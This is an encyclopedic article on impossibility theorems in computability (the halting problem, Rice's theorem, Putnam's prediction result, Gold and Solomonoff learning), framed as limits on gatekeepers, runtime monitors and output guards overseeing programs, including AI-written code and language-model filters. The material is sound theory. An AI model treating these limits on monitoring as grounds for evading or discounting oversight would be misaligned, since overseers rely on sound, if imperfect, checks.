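# Impossibility results for predicting or monitoring the behaviour of arbitrary programs

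## Programs, overseers and the meaning of "arbitrary"

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions a mechanical procedure can answer. Some of its best-known theorems show that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether the program will ever stop, and that the same holds for many other questions about what programs eventually do. The British mathematician Alan Turing proved the first result of this kind in 1936. Later authors extended the argument to other problems, such as predicting a program's next output from its earlier ones, monitoring a program while it runs, and containing or filtering artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

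The results matter when someone wants a guarantee about software that somebody else wrote, such as when an operating system loads a new driver, a browser runs code from a web page, or a company runs code written by an AI model. They are also easy to overstate. Their implications depend on what the overseer can see and on how one reads the word "every".

### Programs are texts

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) modelled a machine on a person calculating on paper, because he needed a definition of "mechanical procedure" exact enough to prove things about. The machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a paper tape divided into squares, each with room for one symbol. It scans one square at a time. Its current condition and the scanned symbol together determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square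 left or right, and which condition it enters next. A table of these rules describes the machine completely. One of Turing's first examples has four conditions and prints 010101… for ever.

Turing then converted the table into a number. He wrote each rule as a short string of letters and replaced each letter with a digit, so the machine that prints 010101… becomes 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. Adding a rule that the machine never uses changes the number but not the output, so many different program texts can produce the same behaviour.

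Every program is a finite text, so programs can be listed, copied and given to other programs as input. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which reads the description of any machine from its tape and computes the same sequence as that machine. It does this by writing out the machine's successive configurations and looking up the applicable rule at each step. An interpreter for a modern programming language does the same job. According to *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), the impossibility proofs need a language in which a program can simulate any other program, with no fixed limit on time or memory, and keep the simulated program's actions from reaching the outside world. Any language that can express every computation and has an interpreter meets these requirements.

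The proofs also need programs that can use their own source code. Arbital's *Quine*, an encyclopedia entry on self-reproducing programs, describes the method as taking a recipe for substituting a text into a program and applying the recipe to itself. An English version is: *Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who follows this instruction writes a copy of it. The same method converts any program that processes a text into one that processes its own source code. Such a program can run a would-be predictor on itself and then do the opposite of what was predicted, as in the halting proof.

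From here on, a *program* is a finite text in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory unless one is stated. An *arbitrary* program is any such program, including one that nobody would write on purpose or one that somebody wrote to defeat the overseer. A *total* program gives an answer on every input.

### Deciding, confirming and translating

Pérez-Acle compares the halting problem, the question of whether a program eventually stops, to waiting for a kettle to boil on a stove that may not work. If the kettle is going to boil, waiting will show it, but no amount of waiting can show that it never will, because it might still boil a minute later. Similarly, anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but a year of running without stopping doesn't show whether it ever will.

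A set is *confirmable* if some procedure eventually outputs yes for every member and never outputs yes for a non-member, though it may run for ever on non-members. The programs that stop form a confirmable set. A question is *decidable* if some procedure always answers it correctly, yes or no, in finite time. Neither definition depends on speed, so a question is decidable even if the procedure needs a billion years to answer it. "Does this program stop within 100 steps?" is decidable, because one can run the program for 100 steps and check, but "Does this program ever stop?" is not. A question is decidable exactly when its yes-cases and its no-cases are both confirmable.

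Logicians extend an impossibility result from one question to another with a *reduction*, a computable translation that preserves the answer. For example, the question of whether a program stops can be translated into the question of whether a program ever prints the digit 1. Given any program, one can mechanically write a second program that simulates the first without printing anything, then prints 1 if the simulation ends. The second program prints 1 exactly when the first one stops. So if no method can determine for all programs whether they stop, no method can predict for all programs whether they print 1. To show that a new question is hard, one translates a question already known to be hard into it, not the other way round.

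### What a program does

An overseer usually cares more about what a program does than how it is written. A *behavioural property* depends only on the program's visible actions and their order, regardless of speed. "Never writes to the part of the disk that starts the computer" is behavioural. "Contains fewer than a million rules" is a property of the program's text, and one can check it by counting. "Opens the safe within 100 steps" is not behavioural either, because two programs may perform the same actions in the same order but take different numbers of steps.

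A program's *trace* is the sequence of actions it performs in one run, such as opening a file, reading it and sending a message. A trace may be infinite. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider's 2006 computer security paper, *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, models a program as a machine with separate tapes for its input, its private working and its trace. The overseer can read only the trace tape while the program runs. An input appears in the trace when the program reads it, but the private working stays hidden unless the model counts part of it as an observable event.

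Computer scientists sort requirements on a trace by how a program can break them. A *safety property* requires that something never happens, such as "no message goes out after the program has read a file". Lamport explains in *Session 9 Liveness* that a finite portion of a run is enough to show a violation of a safety property, even when the run itself is infinite. A *liveness property* requires that something eventually happens, such as "every request eventually gets a reply". In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally defined it as a requirement that some continuation of a run can still satisfy, however the run has begun. A request may still get a reply however long it has waited, so no finite record can show a violation.

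"Safety" in this sense is narrower than the everyday word. A program that does nothing satisfies every rule of the form "never do this". Many ordinary requirements combine safety and liveness. "The program stops with the right answer" combines the safety property "it never stops with a wrong answer" with the liveness property "it eventually stops", and Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement on single runs can be split in this way. Adding a deadline turns the liveness property "nobody waits for ever" into a safety property such as "nobody waits longer than a minute", because a clock and a finite record can then show a violation.

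### Four positions for an overseer

A *gatekeeper* reads a program before it runs and admits or refuses it. Hamlen and colleagues call this static analysis and give standard virus scanners and the type-checkers of some programming languages as examples. The gatekeeper must decide in finite time. It may simulate the program, provided the simulation is sure to end. Once admitted, the program runs without interference.

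*Extrapolation* means predicting a program's next output from its earlier outputs, without seeing the code. The outputs 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 fit Turing's four-condition machine and, equally well, other programs that repeat 0, 1 a million times and then switch to something else.

A *monitor* watches a program's actions while it runs and can intervene, usually by stopping it. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) defines a monitor as having access only to the steps the program has taken so far. This excludes compilers and theorem-provers, which read the program's text to work out all its possible runs. To enforce the rule against sending messages after reading a file, the monitor has to record only whether the program has read a file, and block any later attempt to send. Hamlen and colleagues let their monitors use the program's text as well, so the term covers overseers with somewhat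 different powers.

A *guard* checks a finished output and either passes or blocks it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) uses the term for filters on language models. Its guard checks the prompt along with the output, and may itself be a language model. If the output is a program that someone intends to run, the guard has the same problem as a gatekeeper, because it must judge the code before it runs.

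Overseers in any of these positions may also consult an outside source, such as a human reviewer, whose answers they could not always compute themselves. Logicians call such a source an oracle.

Hamlen and colleagues separate two reasons why an overseer may fail. It may be unable to observe the relevant events, in which case more computing power will not help, or it may have all the relevant information and still be unable to compute the answer. Someone who extrapolates lacks the program's code, so missing information is part of their problem. A gatekeeper has the program's complete text and unlimited time to study it, so the theorems about gatekeepers concern only computation.

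Amer and colleagues use three terms to describe success for gatekeepers, monitors and guards. An overseer is *sound* if it lets nothing forbidden through, *permissive* if it blocks nothing permitted, and *exact* if it is both. (A prediction is simply right or wrong, so extrapolation needs other measures.) The impossibility results concern exactness, because soundness and permissiveness are each trivial to achieve alone. A guard that blocks every output is sound but useless, and one that passes every output is permissive but offers no protection.

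Practical overseers usually give up some permissiveness. Suppose the rule is that a program must eventually stop. Hamlen and colleagues describe a gatekeeper that admits only programs that stop within 100 steps. It is sound, because it never admits an endless program, but it also rejects every program that would stop later. Whether that is acceptable depends on which programs people want to run. Soundness, permissiveness and exactness are all judged against a given rule, so an overseer can be exact even when the rule is badly chosen.

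### Every program and this program

Turing's theorem and its descendants each show that for every method, there is some program on which that method fails. The program may change with the method, and in the proofs it generally does, because each proof constructs the program from the method it refutes. The theorems do not imply that some particular program defeats every method, and taken literally that claim is false. A given program, started on a given input, either stops or runs forever, so a procedure that always prints "stops" or one that always prints "never stops" must be right about it. The hard part is finding out which one is right and giving a reason.

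No universal method exists for the halting problem, but people have correctly determined whether a program halts in a very large number of cases. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the longest run a Turing machine with five states and two symbols can make on a blank tape before stopping is 47,176,870 steps. The proof settles, for each of 181,385,789 machines, whether it ever stops. Most were settled by checking procedures that each handle a large family of machines. These procedures failed on thirteen machines, and contributors wrote a separate proof for each. One of the thirteen enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, far too many for a computer to run step by step. A proof assistant, a program that verifies formal proofs line by line, checked the whole argument.

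The same applies to larger systems. Engineers have proved that a particular operating-system kernel meets its specification. Amer and colleagues point out that such a proof is consistent with the theorems, since it is not a procedure for deciding the correctness of every program. Pérez-Acle stresses that we also can't infer whether a given AI agent will misbehave, or how likely that is, from the fact that no gatekeeper can judge all programs.

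A single program can still be very hard to check. Blanchard and colleagues cite a machine with 25 conditions that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Mathematicians have worked on that conjecture since 1742, and Pérez-Acle still listed it as open in 2026. Another machine, with 744 conditions, stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes, is false.

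The nearest thing to a program that "cannot be checked" is a Turing machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard system of axioms for mathematics. If those axioms are consistent, the machine never stops, but Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that this cannot be proved from the same axioms. The obstacle depends on the choice of axioms, and a mathematician who also assumes that set theory is consistent can prove in one line that the machine never stops.

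## The halting problem and Rice's theorem, 1936–1956

The halting proof takes any proposed method for deciding whether programs stop and constructs a program that the method gets wrong.

### The halting proof

Suppose someone offers a total program D as a halting decider. Given the text of any program p and an input x, D is supposed to answer "halts" if p eventually stops on x, and "runs for ever" if it doesn't. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, present the usual proof that D must fail:

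1. Write a program q that takes the text of a program p as its input. It runs D to find out whether p halts when given p's own text.
2. If D answers "halts", q enters an endless loop. If D answers "runs for ever", q stops at once.
3. Run q on its own text. It now runs D to find out whether q halts on q.
4. If D answers "halts", q loops for ever, so D is wrong. If D answers "runs for ever", q stops, so D is wrong again.

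The argument applies to any program D, whether it simulates programs, searches for proofs or uses an AI model, because q can contain a copy of D. Adding code to D that recognises this copy and treats it separately doesn't help, because q then contains that code too.

For any actual program D, q run on its own text either stops or doesn't, and D gives the wrong answer or none. If D gives none, q waits for ever, and D has failed to report that. Neither case is paradoxical. A commenter in an online discussion, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source*, objects that the proof handicaps the decider by setting it a paradox, but a contradiction arises only if one also assumes that D is always right.

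Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, guided a computer program through a version of the proof for the programming language LISP, and the program verified each step.

### What Turing proved

The machines in Turing's 1936 paper are meant to print digits forever, and Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not appear in the paper. Turing called a machine "circle-free" if it prints infinitely many 0s and 1s, and "circular" if it prints only finitely many. His first impossibility result is that no procedure can determine, for every machine, whether it is circle-free.

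Suppose a procedure could decide whether any given machine is circle-free. A machine could use it to go through all machines in numerical order and list the circle-free ones as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. It could then compute a new sequence whose first digit is the opposite of p₁'s first digit, whose second digit is the opposite of p₂'s second digit, and so on. This machine would be circle-free, so it should be on the list. But its output differs from that of every machine on the list in at least one place.

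Turing then considered whether a procedure could determine if any given machine ever prints the symbol 0. Such a procedure could also be used to determine whether a machine prints infinitely many 0s. For any machine, one could write versions that replace the first k 0s with some other symbol, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A search program could then apply the procedure to each version in turn and print 0 only if it found a version that never prints 0. The original machine prints infinitely many 0s exactly when the search program never prints 0, which the procedure could also determine. The same method works for 1s. A procedure for the printing question would therefore yield a procedure for recognising circle-free machines, which is impossible. Turing used this result to show that no procedure can determine which formulas of first-order logic are provable.

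The halting question translates into the printing question, as shown earlier, and the reverse translation is just as easy, since one can make a program stop as soon as it prints the symbol. Hamkins and Nenu therefore conclude that Turing "essentially" proved that halting is undecidable. The logician Stephen Kleene published the now-familiar halting argument in a 1952 textbook, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book. In *The origins of the halting problem*, Lucas (2021) also credits Kleene with the argument and Davis with the name.

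### Confirming that a program never stops

Running a program is enough to confirm that it halts, if it does, but no procedure can confirm non-halting for every program that runs for ever. Suppose a procedure C eventually output "yes" for every program and input that run for ever, and never for any that halt. One could then decide whether a program halts on a given input by alternating between one step of the program and one step of C until either the program halted or C output "yes". Since the halting problem is undecidable, C cannot exist.

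Some endless runs are easy to recognise, because a machine that returns to exactly the same internal state, tape contents and tape position will loop for ever. Hamkins and Nenu observe that the only difficult runs are therefore those that neither stop nor repeat, such as an endless search through larger and larger numbers.

### Rice's theorem

The halting problem concerns one feature of a program's behaviour, whether it halts. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the undecidability result to nearly all such features. The paper grew out of his doctoral thesis at Syracuse University.

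For this theorem, a program takes a number as input and may return a number. Its behaviour is the table that pairs each input with the number returned, with a blank wherever the program never answers. In its usual modern form, the theorem is:

*Let P be a property that depends only on a program's table. If at least one program has P and at least one program lacks it, then no total program can decide, for every program, whether it has P.*

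Rice himself considered the set of numbers that a program returns over all inputs, instead of the table. The following proof works for both.

Let z be the silent program, which runs for ever on every input and returns nothing. Suppose first that z lacks P. Some other program has P, so choose one and call it q. Now take any machine M and any input w for it, and write a program r that handles an input x in two stages:

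1. Simulate M on w, without returning anything or acting on the outside world.
2. If the simulation ends, run q on x and return its answer.

If M never halts on w, r never finishes the simulation, whatever x is. Its table is then blank, like z's, so r lacks P. If M does halt on w, r returns exactly what q returns, so r has P. We can write r by copying M, w and q into a template, without running it. A decider for P would therefore solve the halting problem, because we could find out whether M halts on w by writing r and checking whether it has P. If z has P instead, we choose a q that lacks it. Then r has P exactly when M never halts on w, so a decider for P would again solve the halting problem.

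For example, let P be "returns 7 on input 0", and let q be the program that returns 7 on every input. Then r returns 7 on input 0 exactly when M halts on w. Later work on AI uses the same construction with a harmful program in place of q.

The proof needs P to be behavioural because r shares q's behaviour but not its text. Since r also contains a simulator and a description of M, it might have more than a million rules even if q has fewer, and we could not then tell from r's length whether M halts. Similarly, q may answer within 100 steps while r takes a billion, because r has to finish the simulation first.

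The proof needs P to be non-trivial because otherwise there would be no suitable q. For example, "has a table that some program can compute" is true of every program, so a decider that always outputs yes is correct. But P is non-trivial, and therefore undecidable, even if the only programs without it are those that compute one particular function.

### What finite evidence can confirm

Rice's theorem rules out methods that always answer yes or no correctly. A method might still be able to confirm one of the two answers. For instance, one can confirm that a program returns 7 on input 0 by running it until it does.

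Rice described a general way to construct properties of this kind. It can be stated in terms of a computable list of tables, each giving answers for finitely many inputs. A program has the property if its own table includes everything in at least one table on the list. To confirm this, one runs the program on more and more inputs, a few steps at a time, until its answers cover a listed table. Rice conjectured that every confirmable behavioural property comes from such a list, and a proof was in print by 1956. Logicians call the result the Rice–Shapiro theorem, after Rice and Norman Shapiro.

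The proof varies the construction of r. Suppose a procedure C confirms a behavioural property P.

The first part of the proof shows that a program cannot lose P by giving additional answers. Suppose p has P, while q gives all of p's answers and some more, but lacks P. We can then write a program r that, on input x, runs p on x while simulating M on w. If the simulation ends, r also runs q on x. It returns whichever answer comes first, and the two can't conflict because q agrees with p wherever p answers. If M never halts, r behaves like p and has P, but if M halts, r behaves like q and lacks P. So C would output yes for r exactly when M never halts, but no procedure can confirm non-halting for every M.

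The second part shows that if a program has P, some finite part of its table must also have P. Suppose q has P, but no finite part of q's table does. We can write a program r that, on input x, simulates M on w for x steps. If M has halted by then, r loops for ever, and otherwise it runs q on x. If M never halts, r behaves like q and has P. If M halts at step 1,000, r answers only inputs below 1,000, so its table is a finite part of q's and it lacks P. Again, by confirming that r has P, C would confirm that M never halts.

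Together these arguments imply that a program has P exactly when its table includes some finite table with P. A computer can list the finite tables with P by writing a program for each finite table and running C on all these programs in rotation.

Rice's own proof of his 1953 theorem relied on a similar idea. He showed that if a confirmable property holds for at least one set of numbers that a program can produce, it also holds for the set of all numbers. If a nontrivial property were decidable, both it and its opposite would be confirmable, so the set of all numbers would both have the property and lack it.

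| Property of a program | Can a procedure confirm that it holds? | Can a procedure confirm that it fails? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at least three inputs | Yes, three answers are enough | No, a third answer may still come |
| Never returns 7 | No, a later answer may be 7 | Yes, one 7 is enough |
| Answers every input | No, any record covers finitely many inputs | No, a missing answer may still come |
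| Returns double its input, for every input | No, any record covers finitely many inputs | No, the program may be slow instead of wrong |

In the last row, one wrong answer would show that the program fails. But a program can also fail by never answering, and no finite record of its run can show that it will never answer.

### A program that tests Goldbach's conjecture

Pérez-Acle gives an example in which the rule is that a program must never open a safe. Like the 25-condition machine described earlier, the program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, but it opens the safe if it finds one:

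1. Start with n = 4.
2. For each whole number a from 2 to n/2, test whether a and n − a are both prime.
3. If some a passes the test, add 2 to n and go back to step 2.
4. If no a passes, open the safe.

The program finds 4 = 2 + 2, then 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5, 10 = 3 + 7, and so on. Each round tests finitely many pairs, and testing whether a number is prime takes finite time, so every round finishes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, every round finds a pair and the program runs for ever without opening the safe. If the conjecture is false, the program reaches the smallest even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes after finitely many rounds, and opens the safe. So the program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true.

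If the program is unsafe, a finite record of the number n and the failed test for each pair could show it, but no record of successful rounds could show that the program is safe. According to Pérez-Acle, there is no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so a program that has reached that point has still not broken the rule. Running a general decider for "never opens the safe" on this program would settle the conjecture. That alone doesn't prove that no such decider exists, since the conjecture may have an undiscovered proof. The construction of r, with "open the safe" as the final action, does prove it.

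The conjecture was still open in early December 2026. Explaining Science (2019), a web page updated in November 2026, reports neither a proof nor a disproof, and Karazoupis (2026) still treated it as a conjecture on 4 December in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (September 2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker form of Goldbach's conjecture: every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Every prime qualifies, since it has one prime factor, but so does 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, which has three. In 2024 Alexander Mangerel had proved this only for sufficiently large even numbers, and only assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The new proof removes both restrictions, and the proof assistant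 Lean has checked it.

This proves that the program would never open the safe if step 2 tested whether a and n − a each have an odd number of prime factors, instead of whether they are prime. The modified program would still run for ever, so nobody could have proved this just by running it.

### What Rice's theorem leaves possible

Rice's theorem shows that no method can reliably determine a behavioural property of arbitrary programs, but proofs about specific programs remain possible. Rice added this qualification straight after stating his result: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." People sometimes take the theorem to mean that nobody can learn anything about a program from its code. The post that opened the online discussion mentioned above makes an argument of this kind, concluding from the general result that one AI agent can't determine from another's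 source code how the other makes decisions. One reply points out the same qualification that Rice made.

The conclusion about agents would follow only if the agent could be any program. Designers who want others to be able to check their agent can write it in a form that is easy to check, or supply a proof with the code. Such a proof is useful only if it proves the right statement. Karazoupis showed this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean. The proof passed every check, but the formal statement was so weak that the pair 3 and 3 satisfied it for every even number from 6 upwards.

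Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. A gatekeeper can always determine whether a program contains a particular instruction. If the language has only one instruction for opening the safe, and a program can't create new instructions as it runs, a program without that instruction will never open the safe. This check is sound but not permissive, because it rejects programs that contain the instruction but never reach it. Questions about what a program does within a fixed time limit are also decidable.

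Another option is to restrict the language. Replies in the online discussion mention Coq and Idris, whose type systems can guarantee that every accepted program halts. But if a language contains only programs that halt on every input, and a computer can list them all, the language leaves out some harmless programs. One example is a program that takes a number n, runs the nth program on the list on n, and adds 1 to the result. It always halts, but no program in the language computes the same function, because for every n its result differs from the nth program's.

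Other behavioural questions can also be undecidable for programs that are guaranteed to halt. For any program M and input w, there is a program that, on input n, simulates M on w for n steps and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program always halts, but it returns 1 on some input exactly when M halts on w, so a general method for deciding whether such programs ever return 1 would solve the halting problem. Rice proved in the same 1953 paper that his theorem still holds for the sets of numbers produced by total programs, and that restricting it further to the simpler class of primitive recursive functions does not help.

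A method for deciding whether programs halt can avoid errors if it is allowed to answer "don't know". For example, it could run a program for up to a million steps and then answer "halts" if the program stopped, "runs for ever" if the program repeated an earlier configuration, and "don't know" otherwise.

The halting proof identifies a case that any such method must leave undecided. Let D be a total program that returns "halts", "runs for ever" or "don't know" and is never wrong. Let q be defined as before, except that it also loops for ever when D returns "don't know". When q runs on its own text, D can't return "halts", because q would then loop, or "runs for ever", because q would then stop. So D returns "don't know", and q runs for ever. Anyone who knows that D is never wrong can work this out and add q to D as a special case. But the same construction gives a new q for the improved D,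 on which it must again return "don't know".

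## Predicting the next output from past outputs, from 1963

Rice's theorem applies to an overseer who has the program's text. An overseer who has only the program's past outputs must extrapolate from them, and in 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computable method of doing so works for every program. His paper *‘Degree of confirmation’ and inductive logic* criticised the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build an "inductive logic", a set of formal rules for calculating how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam called the project misguided and argued that no such rules could achieve what a reasonably good human judge might achieve without them.

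### The do-the-opposite sequence

Suppose a program outputs an endless sequence of bits. A *predictor* is a total program that takes the bits so far and guesses the next one. It *learns* the sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, even if nobody knows when it has made the last one.

Putnam's original proof was fairly involved, but Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a version that takes a few lines. For predictors that guess a definite bit, the proof is as follows. Given any predictor p, write a program q that runs p on the record of q's output so far, starting with the empty record, outputs the opposite of p's guess, and repeats this forever. Since p is total, every round finishes, so q outputs an endless computable sequence, and p is wrong about every bit of it.

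For example, let p guess that the last bit will repeat, with 0 as its first guess:

| Record so far | p's guess | q's output |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

So q outputs 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A predictor that always guesses the opposite of the last bit would learn this sequence easily. But if its first guess is also 0, the sequence that contradicts each of its guesses is 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on, which p learns after one mistake.

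Putnam pointed out that any given predictor can be improved. For instance, a new predictor could guess q's next bit as long as the record matches q's sequence, and copy p's guesses after the first mismatch. It would learn q's sequence and also everything p learns, because any sequence that p learns must differ from q's somewhere. But the new predictor would fail to learn its own do-the-opposite sequence. Putnam concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine" (quoted in Belot 2020, *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*).

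Randomising the predictor's guesses doesn't help. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, points out that the program being predicted can estimate how likely the predictor is to guess 0 or 1 at each step and output the less likely bit, so the predictor does no better than tossing a coin.

As with the halting problem, some method works for each individual case. If a program generates the sequence, a predictor that contains a copy of that program will be right from the first bit, but an overseer who has only the outputs doesn't know which program to copy.

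### Naming the program

The computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied a related task in the 1960s. *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys Gold's model, in which the learner names a program after each new output as its hypothesis about where the outputs come from. The learner *identifies* the sequence *in the limit* if it eventually stops changing its hypothesis and the final program computes the sequence.

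No computable learner can identify every computable sequence in the limit, a result that Freivalds and Zeugmann credit to Gold in *On the Amount of Nonconstructivity in Learning Recursive Functions*. Suppose a learner M could, and take any finite record of bits. If only 0s follow, M must settle on a program for that sequence, and if only 1s follow, it must settle on a program for a different sequence. M's current hypothesis can't be right in both cases, so at least one of these continuations makes M change its hypothesis after finitely many bits. A program can find such a continuation by trying one 0, one 1, two 0s, two 1s and so on. It outputs those bits and then starts a new search from the longer record. The resulting sequence is computable, but M changes its hypothesis infinitely often, so it fails to identify the sequence.

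Learners can still succeed on large classes of sequences. *Extremes in the Degrees of Inferability*, by Fortnow, Gasarch and colleagues, gives two examples, which use sequences of whole numbers instead of bits. The first is the class of sequences that are 0 from some point on. The learner names a program that outputs the numbers seen so far and then only 0s, and it changes its hypothesis only when another non-zero number appears. The second is a class of "self-describing" sequences, in which the number at an agreed position encodes a program for the whole sequence. The learner waits for that number and names the program.

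Each class is easy to learn on its own, but no computable learner can identify every sequence in the two classes combined. Fortnow and colleagues attribute a technique for proving this to Lenore and Manuel Blum, who published it in 1975. So an overseer with a good method for each of two kinds of program can't always combine the two methods into one that works for both kinds.

### What a total predictor can learn

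Belot credits the Latvian computer scientist Jānis Bārzdiņš with the definition of next-value learning, the task of predicting outputs without naming a program. Bārzdiņš and Rūsiņš Freivalds worked on it in Riga in the early 1970s, and the Blums covered it in their 1975 paper. There is an exact description of what total predictors can do:

*A total predictor can learn every sequence in a class exactly when some computable list of total programs includes a program for each sequence in the class.*

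Suppose there is such a list. Given a record of length k, the predictor checks the first k programs on the list and guesses the next output of the first one that agrees with the whole record. If none agrees, it guesses 0. The check always finishes because the programs are total. Suppose the 50th program is the correct one. From the 51st guess on, the check includes that program, so each further mistake must come from one of the 49 programs before it. A program that has made a mistake never agrees with the record again, so there are at most 49 such mistakes.

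Suppose that some total predictor p learns every sequence in the class. For each finite record, there is a program that outputs the record and then continues with p's guesses, treating each guess as the next output. All these programs are total, and a computer can list them. If p learns a sequence, its guesses are right from some point on, so the program that starts from the record up to that point produces the whole sequence.

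Trying programs in order can be slow. Suppose the overseer knows that one of 1,024 total programs is producing the outputs. Trying them one at a time could cost 1,023 mistakes. A majority vote is much better:

1. Run every candidate that agrees with the record so far.
2. Guess the next bit that most of them give.
3. When the actual bit arrives, drop every candidate that was wrong.

If the guess is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong too, and the predictor discards them. Ten mistakes therefore cut 1,024 candidates to one, which must be the correct program. So the predictor makes at most 10 mistakes, however long the program runs. With a million candidates, it makes at most 19.

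No computable list of total programs, meaning programs that never stall, covers every computable sequence. Given any such list, a computer can produce a sequence that differs from the nth program's output at the nth bit. The same argument shows that a language containing only halting programs leaves out some harmless ones. A computer can list *all* programs, but some of them stall, and the predictor could wait forever for their votes. The predictor can't remove the programs that stall, because no general procedure can confirm that a program will keep producing outputs.

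The description above assumes that the predictor answers on every possible record. A predictor can learn more if it has to answer only on records that a sequence in the class could produce. For example, if the first number in a sequence encodes a program for the whole sequence, the predictor can read that number and run the program. It will be right about every later number, although Zeugmann and Zilles prove that no computable list of total programs covers all such sequences. If the first number encodes a program that stalls, the predictor stalls too. This relaxation doesn't help with the class of all computable sequences, because every finite record begins some computable sequence, so the predictor would still have to answer on every record.

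### Oracles and hints

An oracle for the halting problem would be enough to identify every total computable function in the limit. Fortnow and colleagues describe Gold's method for doing this. After each new output, the learner names the first program that halts with the right answer on every input so far. Before running a program, it uses the oracle to check whether the program will halt, so it never gets stuck.

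A weaker oracle is also enough. Adleman and Blum (1991), in *Inductive inference and unsolvability*, proved that identifying all total computable functions is exactly as hard as deciding in the limit whether a program is total, and strictly easier than the halting problem. Deciding in the limit means giving an answer that may change finitely many times before it settles on the right one. Fortnow and colleagues state the result this way: an oracle is enough exactly when it is "high", meaning that a computation with access to it can decide in the limit whether any given program is total.

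A high oracle is enough because the learner can always name the first program that it currently classifies as total and whose outputs have not conflicted with those seen so far. Every program before the first correct one either is not total, in which case the learner eventually rejects it for good, or eventually gives a wrong output. Proving that no weaker oracle is enough is the harder part of the theorem.

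The number of questions also matters. Fortnow and colleagues show that no oracle is enough if the learner may ask only a fixed number of questions about each function. With the halting oracle, finitely many questions are too few even if there is no fixed limit. Gold's learner has to keep asking for ever because each new output requires another check of the program it has already named.

Freivalds and Zeugmann replace the oracle with a short hint. Suppose the outputs come from one of the first n programs in some standard numbering, and the learner is given n and the number k of these programs that are total. After each output, it runs all n programs until k of them have produced outputs for every input so far. Each program that isn't total runs forever on some input, so once all those inputs have come up, the k programs that finish are exactly the total ones. The learner can then name the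 first of these that matches the outputs seen so far. For a million programs, the two numbers take about 40 bits. But no procedure can compute k for every n, since comparing k for successive values of n would show which programs are total.

### Solomonoff's universal predictor

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that learns every computable sequence. It resembles the majority vote, except that the candidates have unequal votes and each gives a probability for the next bit instead of a definite guess.

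Sterkenburg describes the general construction. Each candidate i starts with a positive weight w(i), and the weights add up to at most 1. The predictor's probability for the next bit is the weighted average of the candidates' probabilities. After each bit, the predictor multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that bit, and rescales the weights. If a candidate gave that bit probability zero, its weight drops to zero.

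To measure errors, we can charge a predictor −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that actually came. Giving that bit probability 1 costs nothing, giving it ½ costs 1, and giving it ¼ costs 2. Let μᵢ(x) be the probability that candidate i gives to a whole record x, and let ξ(x) be the weighted average of these probabilities. Since ξ(x) is a sum that includes w(i)μᵢ(x), it is at least that large:

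ξ(x) ≥ w(i)μᵢ(x), and so −log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) + log₂(1/w(i)).

A predictor's total log loss on a sequence is −log₂ of the probability it assigns to that sequence. Because the mixture gives candidate i weight w(i), its total loss on any sequence exceeds candidate i's by at most log₂(1/w(i)), which doesn't grow with the length of the sequence.

If candidate i is the program that produces the sequence, it gives every actual bit probability 1, so the mixture always gives the sequence so far a probability of at least w(i). Each time the mixture favours the wrong bit, it has given the actual bit a probability of at most ½, which at least halves the probability of the sequence. It can therefore favour the wrong bit at most log₂(1/w(i)) times. With 1,024 equally weighted programs, the limit is 10 mistakes, as before. Solomonoff's approach gives shorter programs more weight. Under a suitable coding,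 a program 100 bits long has weight 2^−100, so the predictor makes at most 100 mistakes about its output, however long it runs. If the bits come from a computable random process, such as a biased coin, the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1.

If Solomonoff's predictor were computable, its do-the-opposite sequence would be computable too. The predictor would then have to learn a sequence on which it always fails, so it can't be computable. The practical obstacle is again that no computable list of candidates that never stall is complete.

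The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin made the theory rigorous around 1970 by including the programs that stall. A computer can then approximate from below the combined weight that the candidates give to a record, by running more programs for longer. But predicting a 1 requires dividing the weight of the record followed by 1 by the weight of the record alone. Both estimates keep rising as the computation continues, so their ratio may move up or down.

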